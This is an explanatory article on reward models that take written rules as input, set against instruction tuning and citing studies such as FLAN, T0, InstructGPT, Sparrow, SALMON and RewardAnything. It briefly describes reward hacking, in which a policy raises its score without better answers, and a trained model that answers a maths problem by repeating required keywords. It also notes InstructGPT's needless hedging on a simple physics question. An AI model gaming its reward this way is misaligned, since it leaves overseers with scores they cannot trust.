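# Instruction-following as an analogy for steering reward models with written rules

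## Reward models, instruction-tuned models and the proposed parallel

A reward model scores a language model's answers during training so that high-scoring answers become more common. Most reward models are themselves language models, and most apply a single standard of quality learned from examples of answers that people preferred. Since 2023, several research groups have proposed reward models that also take a written rule, such as "prefer short answers", and score answers by that rule. Their argument rests largely on a comparison with chatbots. They reason that language models learned to carry out written requests they hadn't been trained on, so reward models, which are built in the same way, should be able to learn to apply new rules too.

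### From predicting text to training on scores

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. This stage is called pretraining, and the resulting "base model" does little besides continue text. Lambert (2025) gives an example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B produces George W. Bush's name and then continues with governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his presidency and stops.

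Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Instruction tuning is a kind of fine-tuning in which the model still learns to predict the next token, but the text consists of written requests followed by good responses.

Somebody has to write those responses, and many requests have no single ideal response. It is usually easier to judge which of two answers is better. So developers collect prompts, have a model write two answers to each, and ask a person (or, increasingly, another model) to mark the better one. Each judgement is recorded as a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. It usually doesn't include the reason for the choice.

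To turn a pile of preference pairs into a scorer, developers commonly take the instruction-tuned model and attach a small output layer, which converts the model's internal state at the last token into one number, r. They then train it with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. The formula gives each item a positive strength p and puts the probability that A beats B at p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as e^r turns this into

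P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance for each answer, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. The Bradley-Terry loss, which training pushes down, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the answer the annotator chose. If the chosen answer leads by 2, the loss is 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13, and training moves the scores much harder.

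Only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt matter, because adding 10 to every score changes no probability and no loss. As Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLBFF*, a score of −14.5 is therefore meaningful only when compared with the other answers' scores.

With the reward model finished, the reinforcement learning loop can start. The policy, the language model in training, receives a prompt and writes one or more answers. The reward model scores them. An algorithm then shifts the policy's parameters so that the tokens in high-scoring answers become more probable, and the cycle repeats with new prompts. Many set-ups subtract a penalty from the score. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *SALMON*, write the quantity to maximise as

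r(x, y) − β · KL,

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, KL measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from where they began, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty guards against reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without giving better answers.

### One standard for every use

Suppose two companies want to train the same policy for different products. One needs a customer-service bot that gives brief answers, and the other needs a research assistant that goes into detail. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to show what is wrong with ordinary reward models. Its project page gives sample answers to the question of how to learn Python. One recommends a tutorial, daily practice and a forum in two sentences, while another lists seven steps, with course providers and book titles. The first company should prefer the short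 answer, and the second may well prefer the long one.

A fixed reward model cannot satisfy both companies. It computes r(x, A) − r(x, B) only from the prompt and the answers, so the same answer scores higher for both. Pooling their preference data doesn't help. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the share of annotators who chose each answer. If half of them had the bot in mind and half the assistant, that share is 50%, and the reward model learns to score both answers equally, although each company has a clear favourite. A developer could mention the product in the prompt, which might shift the scores, but that is already a step towards the proposal.

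The problem is worse because preference data don't record why an answer was chosen. Wang and colleagues observe that the most upvoted comment on some Reddit forums is the funniest one, while on the mathematics section of Stack Exchange it tends to be the most correct. A reward model trained on both sets of votes has no label showing whether a comment was preferred for its humor or its accuracy. It can also learn the wrong pattern. Yu and colleagues give the example of a question about extinct bears, where the chosen answer is long and correct and the rejected one is short and wrongly names a mammoth. This pair fits "correct is better" and "longer is better" equally well.

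Tests support the worry about built-in standards. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested two trained reward models and four general-purpose language models prompted to act as judges, using pairs of answers with controlled differences in values and style. When the input neither described the user nor asked for particular values or style, most of the six favoured the more verbose answer; the exception, Gemini-2.5-Flash, leaned towards concise ones. The models also tended to favour secular over traditional positions.

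Changing the standard requires collecting new preference data and training again. According to Lambert, a typical contract with a data supplier runs for about six weeks, a smaller one costs around $500,000, and the buyer should expect to throw away a good part of the early batches. Sun and colleagues report that Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat used 1,418,091 preference annotations, while Dromedary-2, the assistant they trained using a reward model that takes written rules as input, used none. But they first trained that reward model on 160,000 existing human preferences from a public Anthropic data set, so they only avoided collecting new ones.

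The argument from cost has also weakened somewhat since 2023, because language models can now label preference pairs cheaply. Lambert reports that in academic work these synthetic labels perform about as well as human ones, though the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Cheap labels do not remove the need for retraining, however, so a company with forty products would still need forty reward models.

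### The proposal and its argument

The idea of steering reward models with written instructions predates the chatbots to which it is now compared. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) included it in a list of research directions in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They suggested conditioning the reward function on natural-language instructions, which would serve as human-readable task labels. They also gave a reason to hope this would generalise: if the training data covered the space of possible paragraphs densely enough, few new inputs would lie far from it.

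Sun and colleagues built such a model and called it an "instructable reward model". It receives a list of judging principles along with the usual prompt and answer, and outputs a score. They contrast it with Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic in which a language model consults written principles to decide which of two answers is better. That method produces preference pairs without human annotators, but the reward model trained on those pairs never receives the principles. They influence it only through the labels, and their influence is fixed once it is trained. In SALMON, the principles stay in the input, so a developer can reword them while the policy is in training without changing the reward model's parameters.

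Yu and colleagues compare their proposal to instruction-following, which let language models handle diverse tasks without retraining for each one. Given a rule P, a prompt Q and candidate answers X_1 to X_k, the model should produce a score S(P, Q, X_i) for each answer that reflects how well it adheres to P. P may be a single preference or several criteria with an order of priority, and the model should also work with rules that were not in its training data. The only change from r(x, y) is the extra argument P. Which of two answers scores higher can now depend on P, so the bot and the assistant can share a reward model.

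Other groups have arrived at similar designs. Wang and colleagues aimed to combine the breadth of human feedback with the clarity of automatic correctness checks. They trained reward models to decide whether an answer satisfies a named principle, such as code readability, which a user can choose when scoring the answer. *AdaPRA* (2026) extends the approach to software agents that perform long data-science tasks. Its reward model receives its rubrics as input and can revise them.

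Set out as an argument, the parallel runs roughly as follows.

1. Language models that developers tuned on many written requests also carry out requests of kinds absent from the tuning data.
2. Reward models are language models with small changes, and often start from the instruction-tuned model itself.
3. Scoring by a written rule is the same sort of task as carrying out a written request. In both, one piece of text in the input determines what the model should do with the rest.
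4. So a reward model, given suitable training, can learn to score by rules absent from its training data.

This argument from analogy gives a reason to expect the ability but doesn't show how reliable it will be. The second premise is true but supports less than it seems to, because a common origin does not guarantee that an ability survives further training. The reward model in SALMON no longer writes text; it computes a number from its last internal state. If a model like that were trained only on ordinary preference pairs, with no rules in the input, the loss would not reward it for staying sensitive to written rules. The conclusion therefore includes the words "given suitable training".

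The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and how plausible that premise is depends on the kind of reward model. RewardAnything writes out its reasoning before it gives scores and a ranking. For a model of that type, "rank these answers by this rule" is a written request, so one hardly needs an analogy to expect some success. The premise is a conjecture for a model that outputs only a number, because it assumes that instruction-following transfers from one kind of output to another.

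Some direct evidence shows that text in the input can change a model's verdicts. When Ghate and colleagues added a full profile of the user, with about 200 statements of values and four of style, accuracy in the best of their six models rose from 42% to about 75%. With only the relevant preferences in the input, it passed 99%, but this is partly a result of selection, since they had kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 chose correctly under that same condition. The 75% is more informative. Guessing would give 50%, so the profile clearly matters, but about a quarter of the verdicts are still wrong. A user profile also differs somewhat from a rule, because the model has to work out which of the roughly 200 statements bears on the question, whereas a rule usually states the criterion directly.

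### Two meanings of "instruction-following"

The phrase "instruction-following reward model" can mean a reward model that follows instructions itself or one that judges whether a policy followed them. Much research on reward models and instructions concerns the second meaning. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), for example, is a benchmark that tests whether judges and reward models can assess how well a policy's answer followed the user's instructions. It covers single requests, longer conversations and system prompts, which are the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot. If a user asks for a summary in exactly three sentences and the policy writes four, a good reward model should detect the error.

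In that setting, the instruction is given to the policy, and the reward model's standard never changes. It always gives higher scores to responses that comply more. A fixed reward model with no access to rules could do this very well. In the proposal by Sun, Yu and their colleagues, the instruction is given to the reward model and changes its standard. The two kinds of instruction can conflict. If a user asks for a long essay and the developer's rule is to favour brevity above all, a reward model that follows the rule will prefer a short answer to the long one the user requested.

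A developer can write the rule "score each answer by how fully it does what the user asked", and a reward model following that rule would be checking compliance with the user's instructions. But this is only one of many possible rules, and a reward model may apply it well and others badly. A good result on a benchmark like *IF-RewardBench* is therefore weak evidence for the parallel, which concerns rules addressed to the reward model.

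The remaining questions are whether the scores follow the rule, especially when it is new or conflicts with what the preference data favoured, and whether following it is enough. A person who gives a chatbot an instruction reads the reply and can ask again, but a reward model's scores are used directly to train another model. A gap in the rule, or a small but consistent error in applying it, can therefore affect thousands of answers before anyone reads one.

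## How instruction tuning makes a model follow instructions it has not seen

In 2021, two groups used almost the same procedure to test the analogy's first premise, that instruction-tuned language models also follow kinds of instructions they were not trained on. They took public data sets for different language tasks, rewrote each example as a written request, trained a model on some types of task and tested it on types they had left out.

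### Tasks rewritten as requests

Natural language inference, for example, is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A data set for it stores a premise, a hypothesis and a numerical label. A researcher writes a template such as "If X is true, is it also true that Y?", fills in the two sentences and replaces the label with "yes", "maybe" or "no". Researchers can convert translation or summarization data the same way, so one model can train on all of these tasks, with only the wording indicating the task.

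Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, converted 62 data sets in this way, wrote ten templates for each and sorted them into twelve clusters by type of task. Their model, FLAN, started from a pretrained Google model with 137 billion parameters. Before testing on a data set, they removed its whole cluster from training, and sometimes a neighbouring cluster too. The version they tested on inference had no training in paraphrase detection, for instance, because the two tasks are so similar. FLAN beat GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of the time, on 20 of 25 data sets when neither model had worked examples in its prompt. (For this count, Wei and colleagues used whichever template had done best on separate development data.)

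They then held out three clusters of tasks and trained on one other cluster, then two, and so on up to seven. Average performance on the held-out tasks rose with every added cluster except sentiment analysis, and had not levelled off at seven. Using several data sets per cluster instead of one raised it by almost 10%, but extra templates for the same data set made almost no difference. Tuning improved performance on held-out tasks for models of 68 and 137 billion parameters, but made models of 8 billion and below worse.

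Wei and colleagues tested whether FLAN's gains came from the instructions or only from practice on many tasks. They trained one model on bare inputs and outputs, such as "The dog runs." followed by "Le chien court.", and another on inputs labelled with the name of the task and data set. Given written instructions at test time, the model trained with instructions averaged 55.2 on four held-out task clusters, the one trained with names 46.6, and the one trained on bare examples 37.3. Training with instructions therefore helped, but more on some tasks than others. On questions that a model must answer from memory, it more than doubled the score of the bare version, from 25.5 to 56.6. On inference the gain was under six points, perhaps because two sentences and a list of possible answers already show what the task is.

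In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) built a much smaller model, T0, with 11 billion parameters. They held out four types of task from training, including inference and working out what a pronoun refers to. They collected templates from 36 contributors, whom they encouraged to vary the style. One template is written as a question from a Quora administrator who wants to know whether to merge two posts. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out data sets, although GPT-3 is about 16 times larger.

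Like FLAN, T0 improved as the number of training data sets grew, from 39 to 49 to 55. The studies disagree on two other points. When Sanh and colleagues increased the number of templates per data set from one to an average of 5.7, the median score rose on 8 of the 11 held-out data sets, and on 7 of them the results depended less on the wording. Tuning also helped at 3 billion parameters, well within the range where it had harmed Google's models. Sanh and colleagues suggest that their model's different pretraining and their more varied templates explain the discrepancy, but they didn't test either explanation.

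Both models did badly on some tasks that amount to finishing a sentence, which is what pretraining already teaches. On one of these, HellaSwag, T0's median accuracy rose from 34% to 58% when Sanh and colleagues removed the instruction.

This is fairly good evidence for the parallel's first premise, and it gives some support to the third, that scoring by a rule is the same sort of task as carrying out a request. To answer an inference question, a model has to judge two texts. But it chooses its answer from a short list of words, and there is a right answer, whereas a reward model has to grade answers that may all be acceptable.

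### InstructGPT and its reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that classification and question answering made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers used its models for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. So the team built InstructGPT mostly from requests that customers had sent. About 40 contractors wrote example responses and, for 33,000 prompts, ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. The team trained a reward model on the rankings, then used its scores to train GPT-3.

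The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The team also tuned GPT-3 separately on the FLAN and T0 data, using about a million examples of each, and InstructGPT won 78% of comparisons with the FLAN model and 79% with the T0 model. Both of those models did slightly worse than a GPT-3 tuned only on responses to about 13,000 prompts, without a reward model. The comparison favored InstructGPT because its test prompts came from the same source as its training prompts, though from different customers. Still, training on thousands of requests like the ones customers make seems to help more than training on a million requests of other kinds.

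The evidence that InstructGPT can follow requests unlike its training data is limited. More than 96% of that data was in English and very little involved code, yet the model could write a story in French and answer questions about a program. Ouyang and colleagues show this with prompts they selected and give no success rate. They add that the model often replied in English to a request in another language, and that it did worse when a request contained several explicit constraints. They didn't vary the number of training tasks, so their comparison with FLAN and T0 is their only evidence on whether that number matters.

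InstructGPT learned to follow instructions from a reward model that received no written rules. The team gave detailed written guidelines to its contractors instead, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The contractors put helpfulness to the user first for the training data, but the team asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluation. People can make that switch after reading a paragraph, but the reward model couldn't because its input had no place for the guidelines.

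Some of the guidelines' meaning was also lost when they were turned into scores. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this habit came from a guideline telling contractors to reward humility about what one knows, but a person would see that the guideline does not apply to this question.

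The InstructGPT paper tested whether its reward models generalized to new people. Reward models trained on the rankings of four groups of contractors predicted the preferences of a fifth group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose rankings were in the training data. All of these contractors worked for the same team on the same project, so the result is little evidence of how well a reward model would apply a new standard. InstructGPT's success shows that a fixed reward model can judge answers to a very wide range of requests, but it is not evidence that a reward model can follow instructions itself.

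### Doubts about what the tuning teaches

A model may answer a new request correctly without having used the request. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested this with more than 30 templates for inference. Some described the task, while others were irrelevant or asked for something else. T0++, the version of T0 trained on the most datasets, reached 78% accuracy both when the template asked whether the inference was justified and when it asked whether the text was grammatical. All the sentences were grammatical, so the model would have scored 52.7% if it had been judging grammar. A template containing only a complaint about Middle English inflections still produced 72% accuracy.

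The model apparently treated the pair of sentences as a familiar-looking task and answered as it usually did. The choice of answer words mattered more than the question. When Webson and Pavlick gave a smaller T0 a few examples, it learned faster from a misleading question with the answers "yes" and "no" than from a proper question with the answers "cat" and "dog". More encouragingly, when the models were given no examples, T0++ was the only one whose accuracy differed significantly between proper templates and every other category, which suggests that broader tuning makes a model more sensitive to what the instruction means. These models date from 2021, so the experiment shows one way a model can fail but not how often current models fail that way.

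Reward models could easily fail in the same way. Suppose a test consists of 100 pairs of answers, each with a rule, and in 80 of them the rule favours the answer most people would prefer without it. A reward model that ignores every rule and always picks the answer most people would prefer scores 80%. Only the other 20 pairs can show whether the rules had any effect, and a single accuracy figure combines them with the rest.

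Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, raise a different doubt. They trained Llama-2-7B on 1,030 good responses with the instructions deleted, and it still followed instructions, although it could not learn from this data which response belongs to which request. A judge model preferred its answers to those of a normally instruction-tuned version 43.3% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the untuned model; 50% would mean equal quality. Training only on poems gave 22.9%, and training only on mathematics problems gave 23.7%, even though the test requests covered many subjects. Training on chess games did not work, because the model then mostly produced more chess. Three handwritten adjustments to the untuned model's word probabilities (end sooner, repeat less, and make 15 particular words more or less likely) gave 24.4% without any further training.

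Their explanation is that the model had already learned in pretraining which responses fit which instructions. To test this, they compared the probability that models assigned to an instruction's real response with the probability they assigned to a response to some other instruction. The untuned Llama assigned the real response a higher probability 80.4% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version did so 77.4% of the time. On this account, tuning mostly makes the model produce text that looks like a response.

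This is partly encouraging for reward models, because ranking two texts by how well they fit an instruction is a kind of scoring, and the untuned model could already do it. But that ranking was easy because the wrong text answered a different question, while a reward model usually has to choose between two answers to the same question. If tuning mainly brings out what a model learned in pretraining, it should work best for tasks that resemble the pretraining text. The web has many reviews and marked essays, which a generative reward model can draw on when it writes an assessment. Very little web text goes from a rule and an answer to a bare number such as 3.71, so a scalar reward model probably has more to learn. Hewitt and colleagues did not test reward models, so this last step is conjecture.

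Their result seems to conflict with the FLAN experiment, in which training without instructions lowered performance by 18 points, but the two studies measured different things. Hewitt and colleagues asked a judge which reply was better overall, while Wei and colleagues checked whether the model had done a specific task correctly. It seems easy to get sensible replies from a model, but getting it to do exactly what an instruction specifies, as a reward model must when applying a written rule, seems to take more training.

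### Unfamiliar constraints, and many at once

Researchers measure that precision with constraints a program can check, such as a word limit. The best-known test, IFEval, uses 25 types of constraint, and by mid-2025 some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on it. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which keeps IFEval's set-up but uses 58 new types of constraint, such as writing two declarative sentences for every question. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench, because much of the apparent skill on IFEval had been familiarity with its 25 types.

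These scores are well over a year old, so they are a poor guide to today's best models. The training experiments are still more relevant. Pyatkin and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning on the IFEval constraints and 29 other types. Programs checked each answer and supplied the reward. An 8-billion-parameter Tülu model rose from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, although none of IFBench's 58 constraint types appeared in training. Training on a greater variety of constraints helped, and so did putting up to five or six in one prompt, even though IFBench prompts contain at most two.

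They also varied the numbers inside the constraints. A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than one trained on the tested range. Training on a wider range that included the tested one worked as well or better. So generalization was strongest when the training data surrounded the test case, much as Leike and colleagues had expected for reward models.

The training lowered the Tülu model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general response quality, from 33.5 to 21.3. In one extreme case, a model answered a mathematics problem by repeating the required keywords over and over.

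Many of the 2026 tests put large numbers of constraints in one prompt. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports that nearly all the models it tested complied noticeably less when a prompt had more than 15 constraints. Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models were more reliable on constraints at the start of a list, while Claude and Gemini models were more reliable on those nearer the end. Reordering a long rubric might therefore change the scores it produces.

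Models score lowest on tests that require them to satisfy every constraint at once. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes AgentIF, a test built from the long instructions of real software agents, on which the best model studied fully met fewer than 30% of the instructions. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) cites a test of tool use in which no model completed more than 20% of tasks while keeping to every constraint. These scores make models look worse at meeting individual constraints than they are, because small error rates compound. If a model meets each of 20 constraints 95% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all 20 only 36% of the time (0.95^20). Some of the loss is also easy to repair. *Instruction Capacity* notes that repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often brings compliance back to 90–100%.

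The newest tests also widen the range of constraints. *LIFT* (October 2026) introduces a benchmark with constraints on content and constraints that apply to only part of the text, and reports that no other known benchmark combines both with a released training set. *ComplexIF* (November 2026) tested 14 models on conversations with several turns and several constraints, and concluded that the benchmark is far from solved. Its tasks are feasible, since a strong model solved each one during the benchmark's construction. Models now seem to have much less trouble following one clear instruction than following a whole set of them every time.

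### What generalization depends on

Variety in the training instructions has the most consistent support. More types of task helped FLAN, more data sets helped T0, and more types of constraint helped on IFBench. Variety seems necessary for accuracy, although the model trained on poems shows that basic instruction-following does not require it. The kind of variety also matters. Ten ways of phrasing the same task did little for FLAN, and training GPT-3 on the benchmark tasks in the FLAN and T0 data prepared it poorly for customers' requests. For reward models, this suggests collecting rules that require different judgements, which is harder than rewording a few rules many times.

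A capable pretrained model matters too. The best reason, from Hewitt and colleagues, is that much of the ability to follow instructions is there before tuning starts. Parameter count is a poor guide to that ability, since FLAN's method hurt performance at 8 billion parameters, T0's helped at 3 billion, and Llama-2-7B needed hardly any tuning.

The training tasks may also have to be impossible to solve without reading the instruction, but the evidence for this is indirect. Webson and Pavlick show that a model can ignore an instruction when the input alone reveals the task, and training on such inputs does little to correct this. None of these studies compared two training sets that differed only in this respect. Hewitt and colleagues even got instruction-following from data with no instructions in it, although their test would not have detected a model that followed instructions loosely. The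 condition probably matters more for reward models than for chatbots. In an ordinary preference pair, the chosen answer is often better by almost any standard, so a reward model can learn to score the pair correctly without using the rule.

Generalization itself seems to depend less on whether anyone can check the output. Wei, Sanh and their colleagues trained models on fixed answers, without checking what the models wrote, and the models still generalized. Pyatkin and colleagues compared reinforcement learning, in which a program checks each new attempt, with training on ready-made preference pairs that the same programs had sorted. Checking each attempt added nine or ten points on IFEval, whose constraints were in the training data, but only one to three on the unfamiliar constraints of IFBench. But checking is essential for finding out whether a model has generalized. Anyone can count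 the sentences in a summary, but a developer can't tell from a score of 3.71 which rule produced it, or whether any rule did. To find out, the developer has to change the rule and see whether the score changes as it should.

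## How a written rule enters the reward calculation

Adding a written rule P to a reward model's input turns r(Q, X), its score for answer X to question Q, into S(P, Q, X). Suppose a question has two correct answers, one short and one long, and a reward model scores them under two rules:

| Rule P | Score of short answer | Score of long answer | Probability that the short answer is better |
|---|---|---|---|
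| "prefer brevity" | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| "prefer detailed examples" | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.17 |

The last column comes from the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry formula. The short answer leads by 1.5 under the first rule and trails by 1.6 under the second.

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, relate the two kinds of score. They treat a rule, or any other added context, as an extension of the prompt, and define the score without a rule as an average:

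r(Q, X) = Σ_P p(P | Q) · S(P, Q, X),

where p(P | Q) is the probability that someone who asks Q has rule P in mind. If the two rules above are equally likely, the short answer averages 1.15 and the long one 1.20, so r barely separates them. Ordinary preference training doesn't compute exactly this average, as Pitis and colleagues point out, but pooling the two probabilities in the table gives the same 49%.

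They also split the error in a score gap into two parts: the reward model's error in applying the right rule, and the difference made by using the wrong rule. The total error is at most the sum of the two. A very specific rule moves the difficulty from the first part to the second. For example, a rule that named the best answer would be trivial to apply, but its author would already need to know that answer.

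### A classifier for broken rules

DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow had 23 rules, including bans on financial advice and on pretending to have a body. To enforce them, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues fine-tuned Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, as a classifier (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022). Its input is a dialogue, then one rule, then the question of whether Sparrow followed that rule. The probabilities it assigns to "Yes" and "No" give the probability that Sparrow broke the rule at some point in the dialogue. Here, S(P, Q, X) is a number between 0 and 1, and the dialogue replaces Q and X.

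For training data, paid participants tried to make the chatbot break a particular rule and then judged whether it had. The team collected 14,576 dialogues and trained one model on all the rules together. The number of ratings per rule ranged from 284 for the rule against sexual aggression to 4,302 for the rule against claiming feelings or opinions.

The team randomly assigned 70% of the dialogues to training and 30% to testing. It did not hold out any rules, so the test measures how the classifier handles new conversations under familiar rules, not how it handles unseen rules. Glaese and colleagues also expected the design to need more work before it could handle hundreds or thousands of rules.

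They did test whether stating the rule helps. Using the same 538 dialogues, they trained a rule-conditioned classifier and a general one that received no rule text, and had both predict whether Sparrow had broken any rule at all. For the rule-conditioned classifier, they took the highest probability across the rules. It reached an AUC (the chance that a classifier ranks a random dialogue with a violation above a random one without) of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the general classifier. With half the training data, the figures were 0.81 and 0.69. This is decent evidence for stating rules, but the classifiers differed in more than the rule text. The general classifier used a new output layer instead of the words "Yes" and "No", and it learned from one merged label per dialogue instead of a label for each rule.

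In another experiment, they first tuned Chinchilla on a collection of tasks phrased as instructions, as Wei and colleagues had done for FLAN, and then trained it on the rule data. The instruction tuning did not significantly improve its predictions of rule violations. This is only slight evidence against the parallel with instruction tuning, because instruction tuning should help most with unfamiliar rules and the test contained none.

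Chinchilla processes text from left to right, so if the rule comes after the dialogue, the model can process the dialogue once and reuse the result for every rule. The amount of computation then grows slowly with the number of rules, but the model's internal representation of the dialogue cannot depend on the rule. Putting the rule first removes this limit, but the model must then process the whole dialogue again for each rule.

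### Scalar reward models with a rule in the prompt

A developer can turn an ordinary scalar reward model into a rule-conditioned one by adding the rule to its input text. The output layer stays the same:

S(P, Q, X) = w · h(P, Q, X) + b,

where h is the model's internal state at the last token, and w and b are the output layer's weights and constant. The training examples have to change, however. Each one now consists of a rule, a question and two answers, with a label for the answer that the rule favours. SALMON has this design, and Sun and colleagues place the principles after the answer, as in Sparrow's template.

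Wang and colleagues do without the new output layer. They give Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct a question, an answer and a principle, train it to predict "Yes" or "No", and define the score as

S(P, Q, X) = log p(Yes) − log p(No).

A score of 0 means that "Yes" and "No" are equally probable, and a score of 2 means that "Yes" is about seven times as probable. Each label applies to a single answer rather than a pair. The labels are binary because annotators tend to disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4 on a five-point scale. Wang and colleagues expect more disagreement when the scale measures something as narrow as concision.

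This version probably requires less instruction-following ability than a new output layer does. An instruction-tuned model can already answer yes-or-no questions about a text, whereas a new layer starts from random weights and must be trained to produce scores. Both kinds are fast. Wang and colleagues' scalar model uses only as much computation as generating a single token and finishes a task in under a tenth of a second.

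### Prompted judges and generative reward models

A language model can also supply the reward without this training. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-3 with four pieces of text: a description of the task, the user's objective, an account of what the agent being trained had just done, and a question asking whether this met the objective. A short program converted the reply into a reward of 1 or 0. The agents played simple economic games and negotiated over books, hats and balls.

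In some of these games, the objective was a well-known concept, such as equal payoffs or the highest total payoff, and the prompt contained no examples. GPT-3's labels were correct 61% of the time, compared with 19% when the prompt left out the objective. Agents trained with these labels as their reward chose a suitable outcome 88% of the time, compared with 54% when the prompt left out the objective. The agents could be more accurate than the labels because an agent needed to find only one suitable outcome, while a label counted as wrong if it included any unsuitable one.

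Negotiating styles such as "stubborn" are harder to define, so the prompt contained three sample negotiations, each with a verdict and a short explanation. The labels were 90% accurate, and agents trained on them showed the right style 80% of the time, close to the 84% for agents trained on the true reward. The explanations seem to have mattered a great deal, since in a game about splitting money, removing the explanation from a prompt with a single example cut labelling accuracy by an average of 32%. Some of this success comes from learning by example, so it is weaker evidence of how well a model can apply a written rule alone. GPT-3 is far behind current models, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

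A reward of 1 or 0 is coarse. Under "prefer brevity", answers of 20 and 40 words might both earn a 1, so the reward would not push the policy toward the shorter one. Kwon and colleagues suggested using the probabilities the language model assigns to each word as a finer reward, and Wang and colleagues' formula does much the same.

A generative reward model takes the same input, but it is trained to score and writes an assessment before it does so. Wang and colleagues built one from Qwen3-32B that reasons about the conversation and the principle, then answers "Yes" or "No". They compute the score from the probabilities of those two words, as before. RewardAnything instead assesses all the answers to a question together, in one list.

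In this last design, an answer's score can also depend on the other answers in the list and on their order, so strictly speaking the design does not compute S(P, Q, X). Wang and colleagues measured the effect of order when they ran Yu and colleagues' model on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs that mostly tests correctness. The model picked the better answer 77.1% of the time when that answer came first and 65.1% when it came second. Scoring each answer separately avoids this problem.

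Reasoning before scoring helps on some tests and seems to hurt on others. Wang and colleagues' generative model scored higher than their scalar model on JudgeBench (81.4% to 76.3%) but lower on PrincipleBench (83.8% to 91.6%), their own test of principles such as clarity and avoiding repetition. They suspect that models trained to reason about mathematics and code give correctness too much weight. The two reward models also started from different language models, so the reasoning may not explain the whole difference. PrincipleBench is a weak test of whether a model uses the rule, since an ordinary Bradley-Terry model that never received the principle scored 89.5%. The generative model is about a hundred times slower than the scalar one, which matters when a training run needs millions of scores.

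### Averaging over instructions

Xue (2025), in *PIRA*, adds an instruction to a scalar reward model for a different purpose. Xue had a language model draft ten evaluation instructions and then revised them by hand. One concerns truthfulness, another staying on topic, another clarity and concision. The final score averages over K of them:

R(Q, X) = (1/K) · Σ_k S(t_k, Q, X),

where t_k is the k-th instruction. (A second average, over random variations of the output layer, steadies the score further.)

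R has no argument P, so the reward model again has a single standard for every use. During training, Xue picks one of ten instructions at random for each preference pair, but the label is the same whichever instruction is picked. The loss therefore trains the model to rank the answers the same way under all ten instructions, which is the opposite of what a rule-conditioned reward model should learn.

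The instruction still improves accuracy. On one cleaned set of human preferences, it raised the accuracy of a reward model built on LLaMA3-8B from 64.3% to 73.0%, and averaging over four instructions added only another 0.9 points. On a second data set, the instruction raised accuracy from 67.2% to 69.2%, and averaging raised it to 69.5%. Xue argues that without an instruction, a new output layer has to learn from the data alone that the task is to score an answer. Averaging mostly reduces noise. Going from one instruction to six cut the standard deviation of the accuracy from 1.8 to 1.2 but took six times as much computation.

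The gain of nearly nine points is on the high side, since the full method added only two points on the same data with a smaller Qwen model. Xue's experiments also lack an irrelevant instruction as a control, which Webson and Pavlick used for T0. Without that control, we cannot tell whether the reward model uses the meaning of the instructions or merely benefits from a fixed cue that a scoring task is coming.

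### Scores under different rules have no common scale

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so a constant added to both has no effect on it. With rules in the input, that constant can be different for every rule as well as for every question. If it is c(P, Q), the difference between answers A and B is

(S(P, Q, A) + c(P, Q)) − (S(P, Q, B) + c(P, Q)) = S(P, Q, A) − S(P, Q, B),

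whatever the value of c(P, Q). Nothing in the preference data determines that value.

Suppose training had added 3 to both scores under "prefer detailed examples", making them 3.3 and 4.9. The short answer would still have a 17% chance of being better under that rule. It would score 3.3 for detail and 2.0 for brevity, but that wouldn't mean it is more detailed than it is brief.

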